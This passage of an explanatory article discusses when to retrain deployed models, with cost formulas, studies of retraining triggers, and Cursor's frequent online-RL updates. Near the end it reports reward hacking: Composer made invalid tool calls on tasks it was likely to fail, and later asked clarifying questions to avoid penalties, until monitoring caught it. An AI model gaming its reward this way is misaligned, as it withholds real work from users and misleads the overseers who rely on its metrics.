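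Now suppose that \$500 of the \$5,000 pays for GPUs, including failed runs, and the rest for labels and validation.

| Change in prices | Cost of a refresh | Best interval | Total cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$5,000 | 10.0 weeks | \$1,000 |
| GPUs at half price | \$4,750 | 9.7 weeks | \$975 |
| GPUs free | \$4,500 | 9.5 weeks | \$949 |
| Labels and validation at half price | \$2,750 | 7.4 weeks | \$742 |

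Free GPUs would bring the next refresh forward by less than four days. The best interval between refreshes varies with the square root of the refresh cost, so cutting that cost to a quarter would only halve the interval. Daily refreshes would be the best choice only if the whole refresh cost about one dollar or the damage grew about 4,900 times as fast.

Delaying a model's release does not change the best retraining interval, as long as the delay is shorter than the interval, because every model becomes older by the same amount. Each week of age adds \$100 to the weekly damage, so three weeks of testing would add \$300, whatever the schedule.

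The formula applies only when damage grows at a constant rate. Suppose instead that a new tariff makes the damage jump to \$1,000 a week and stay there. One refresh right after the change pays for itself in five weeks, and a second gains nothing. On the ten-week schedule, the company would wait five weeks on average to correct the error. If nothing else changed that year, the other four refreshes would waste \$20,000.

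It also fails if damage jumps soon after *every* release and then levels off, as when the cache verifier lost most of its measured advantage in one step. If damage reaches \$1,000 a week within days of any refresh, the weekly cost is about \$1,000 plus $C/\tau$, which keeps falling the longer the company waits, so the company should not refresh at all. An operator who measured only the first week would set $a$ to \$1,000 and refresh every three weeks.

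Models in other fields age both slowly and quickly, sometimes within the same product. *Drafting for the Players* (2026) replayed 2.8 years of an online battle game to see how often a model that evaluates each team's choice of characters needed retraining. Without any maintenance, the model was on average 1.00 percentage point less accurate than one retrained after every monthly version of the game. Retraining every three versions, with its statistics refreshed in between, reduced the loss to 0.02 points, and retraining every six versions reduced it to 0.06. But a second model, which uses the players' own records, lost a fifth of its accuracy gain when the records were a week old and 40% when they were a month old. The loss only doubled when the delay grew about fourfold, so it was not proportional to the delay, and the square-root formula would be misleading here.

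*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports that a six-month-old model in an advertising system lost 3.40 points of its gain, while stored summaries of users' histories lost quality more slowly. None of these systems is a language model, so an operator can't rely on their intervals for a chatbot. The operator has to measure $a$ directly, by running the old and new models on the same recent requests at each refresh and putting a price on the difference.

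### Rules that weigh the cost against the damage

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, drop the assumption of a straight line and forecast the damage instead. Over $T$ periods, they minimise

$$\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{error}(t),$$

where $R$ is the number of retrainings and $\text{error}(t)$ is the error rate in period $t$ of whichever model is then in use. The constant $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Their method has four steps:

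1. Test several past models on later data, and fit a simple regression that predicts error from a model's training date, the test date and the amount of change in the data.
2. Forecast the errors of the current model and of models not yet trained, with a range of uncertainty for each.
3. Add up the forecast costs to the end of the horizon, once for retraining now and once for keeping the old model.
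4. Choose the option whose cost is lower at the 95th percentile, which guards against an unlucky forecast.

They also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings that can be worthwhile,

$$R \le T - \sqrt{\alpha / L},$$

where $L$ is the most that training one period later can reduce the error. In the phone company's case $\alpha/L$ is \$5,000 divided by \$100, or 50, and its square root is about 7.1. A company that plans to replace its chatbot within eight weeks should therefore not refresh it at all. Over a full year the limit is 44 refreshes, far above the five that the ten-week schedule makes, so it is useful mainly for short horizons.

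In Regol and colleagues' experiments, change detectors retrained equally often whether retraining was cheap or expensive, because they don't account for its cost. On electricity prices, one version of ADWIN averaged 1.0 retraining in both cases, while the researchers' forecasting method averaged 2.5 when retraining was cheap and 0.1 when it was expensive. The forecasting method had the lowest combined cost on six of the seven datasets, and an earlier cost-aware method did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. The models were decision trees for tabular data and neural networks for wildlife photographs. Regol and colleagues cite large language models as expensive to retrain, but they didn't test one. Their main experiments also relied on seven earlier periods of data and models, which a company with a new chatbot doesn't have.

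Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, start from a fixed budget and need only a record of past losses. Every update adds to a "debt", and time pays it down:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; Q_t + \lambda \pi_t - \bar\lambda\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the cost of an update, $\bar\lambda$ is the average spending allowed per step, and $\pi_t$ is 1 if the model is updated at step $t$ and 0 if not. If an update costs 1 and the allowance is 0.1, each update adds 0.9 to the debt, and nine steps without an update bring it back down. The software updates the model when the expected gain is large enough to justify the current debt. In practice, it estimates the gain from how far the loss is above its lowest past value and how much the loss has just risen.

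On a set of photographs and drawings whose style changed in sudden bursts, this method averaged 72.8% accuracy, against 65.1% for a calendar schedule with the same budget. The only test on text used TinyBERT, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of reviews. The method scored 81.4% and the calendar schedule 80.0%, with a spread of about 3 points for each, so the difference may be noise. Piaseczny and colleagues also tuned two constants of their method for each dataset and pattern of drift, an advantage the calendar schedule didn't have.

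These results seem to contradict Dasari's, since updating on an alarm did better than updating on a fixed schedule. Budgets explain part of the difference, because RCCDA's allowance builds up over time and early false alarms can't use it all. Each run also had several changes, and an update was a handful of training steps rather than a full retraining. Simpler alarms did worse than the fixed schedule in many of the same tests.

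On text, RCCDA could also waste updates. If customers started writing less predictable messages, the loss would stay above its lowest recorded value, and the rule would keep triggering updates that don't improve the model.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, separates the two questions of whether the domain has changed and whether acting is worth the money. The rule is to retrain when

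$$P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of staying wrong}}.$$

If a refresh costs \$5,000 and an uncorrected change would cost the phone company \$1,000 a week for the 20 weeks until its next planned release, the company should retrain when the probability of a change exceeds 5,000/20,000, or 25%. Evidence far too weak to prove a change can therefore justify retraining. If the next release is only four weeks away, retraining could save at most \$4,000, so the company should wait even if the change is certain. In Katz's example, retraining costs about \$1,000, including four hours of an engineer's time at \$150 an hour, and stale forecasts cost \$500 a day. Retraining is then worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days.

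Katz recommends estimating the probability partly by training a small "shadow" model on recent data. If it clearly outperforms the deployed model, the domain has changed. If both do badly, the problem may be the labels or the software. The estimate can also start higher around known events, such as a product launch. Katz reports no experiments, and the rule's reliability depends on the accuracy of its two inputs. Drift scores need to be checked against past changes before a score of 0.25 can be treated as a 25% probability.

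A clever trigger may not add much. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) tested when to choose a new form of forecasting model. A simple alarm based on forecast errors was as accurate as updating at every opportunity, but so was a fixed schedule with the same number of updates as the alarm. The saving therefore came from updating less often, not from choosing the right moments. Any test of a trigger should compare it with a fixed schedule that makes the same number of updates.

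Fixed schedules can also fail badly. *ERRAND* (2026) studied how to keep an AI agent's stored facts up to date. A schedule based on published estimates of how quickly each kind of fact expires had a success rate of 68.3% while those estimates held, but 46.7% once the facts changed in other ways. The study's own method, which adapts to observed changes, stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. The study tested updates to stored facts, not to a model's weights. TinyBERT is the only language model on which anyone tested the retraining rules, and it doesn't generate text.

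### Updating several times a day

Some companies already update far more often than any of these examples would justify. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) tested recommendation models that are updated every five minutes, with three to five minutes of training per hour. The clearest case with language models is Tab, a model in Cursor's code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described training Tab on users' reactions. They reported that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

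The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had to dismiss fewer bad ones.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they produced a new version as often as every five hours. Each version has to pass regression tests before release. In a comparison between groups of users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

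Frequent retraining of a language model is feasible, but Cursor's circumstances are unusually favourable. Users label the output as a side effect of their work, usually within seconds for Tab and within an hour for Composer. Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours. A support desk with 1,000 chats a day would take 90 years to collect that many. A bad suggestion briefly distracts a programmer, while a wrong answer about a contract can cost a customer money. Cursor also controls its own weights and releases, and it spreads the cost of each update over all its users.

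Cursor updates its model this quickly mainly because of its training method, not because of drift. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so each step requires a new release. Neither post compares frequent updates with monthly ones or measures how quickly an old version becomes outdated. GitHub reports several major updates to its similar edit-suggestion model since launch, not several a day.

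Fast feedback can also reinforce bad behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. A support chatbot rewarded for short chats could similarly learn to end them early.

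Frequent updates therefore need an automatic check that can stop a release. A 2026 master's thesis includes one in a full pipeline for text classifiers. The pipeline automatically measures how far new samples have drifted, retrains the classifier on the most drifted ones, and rejects unsafe updates before they reach users. On Amazon reviews and news headlines, it clearly outperformed the original model and needed much less computing and labelling than retraining every year from scratch or on all past data.

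*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) reports results for a similar check on a document classifier. The check approved two real improvements and blocked a deliberately corrupted version, whose F1 score had fallen from 0.609 to 0.345. A drop that large is easy to catch, and three decisions are little evidence of how well the check would catch smaller regressions. The check also used a fixed set of test questions and wasn't tried on documents that change over time. Under real drift, a fixed test could block a correct update and approve the outdated model, so someone has to update the test before the model.
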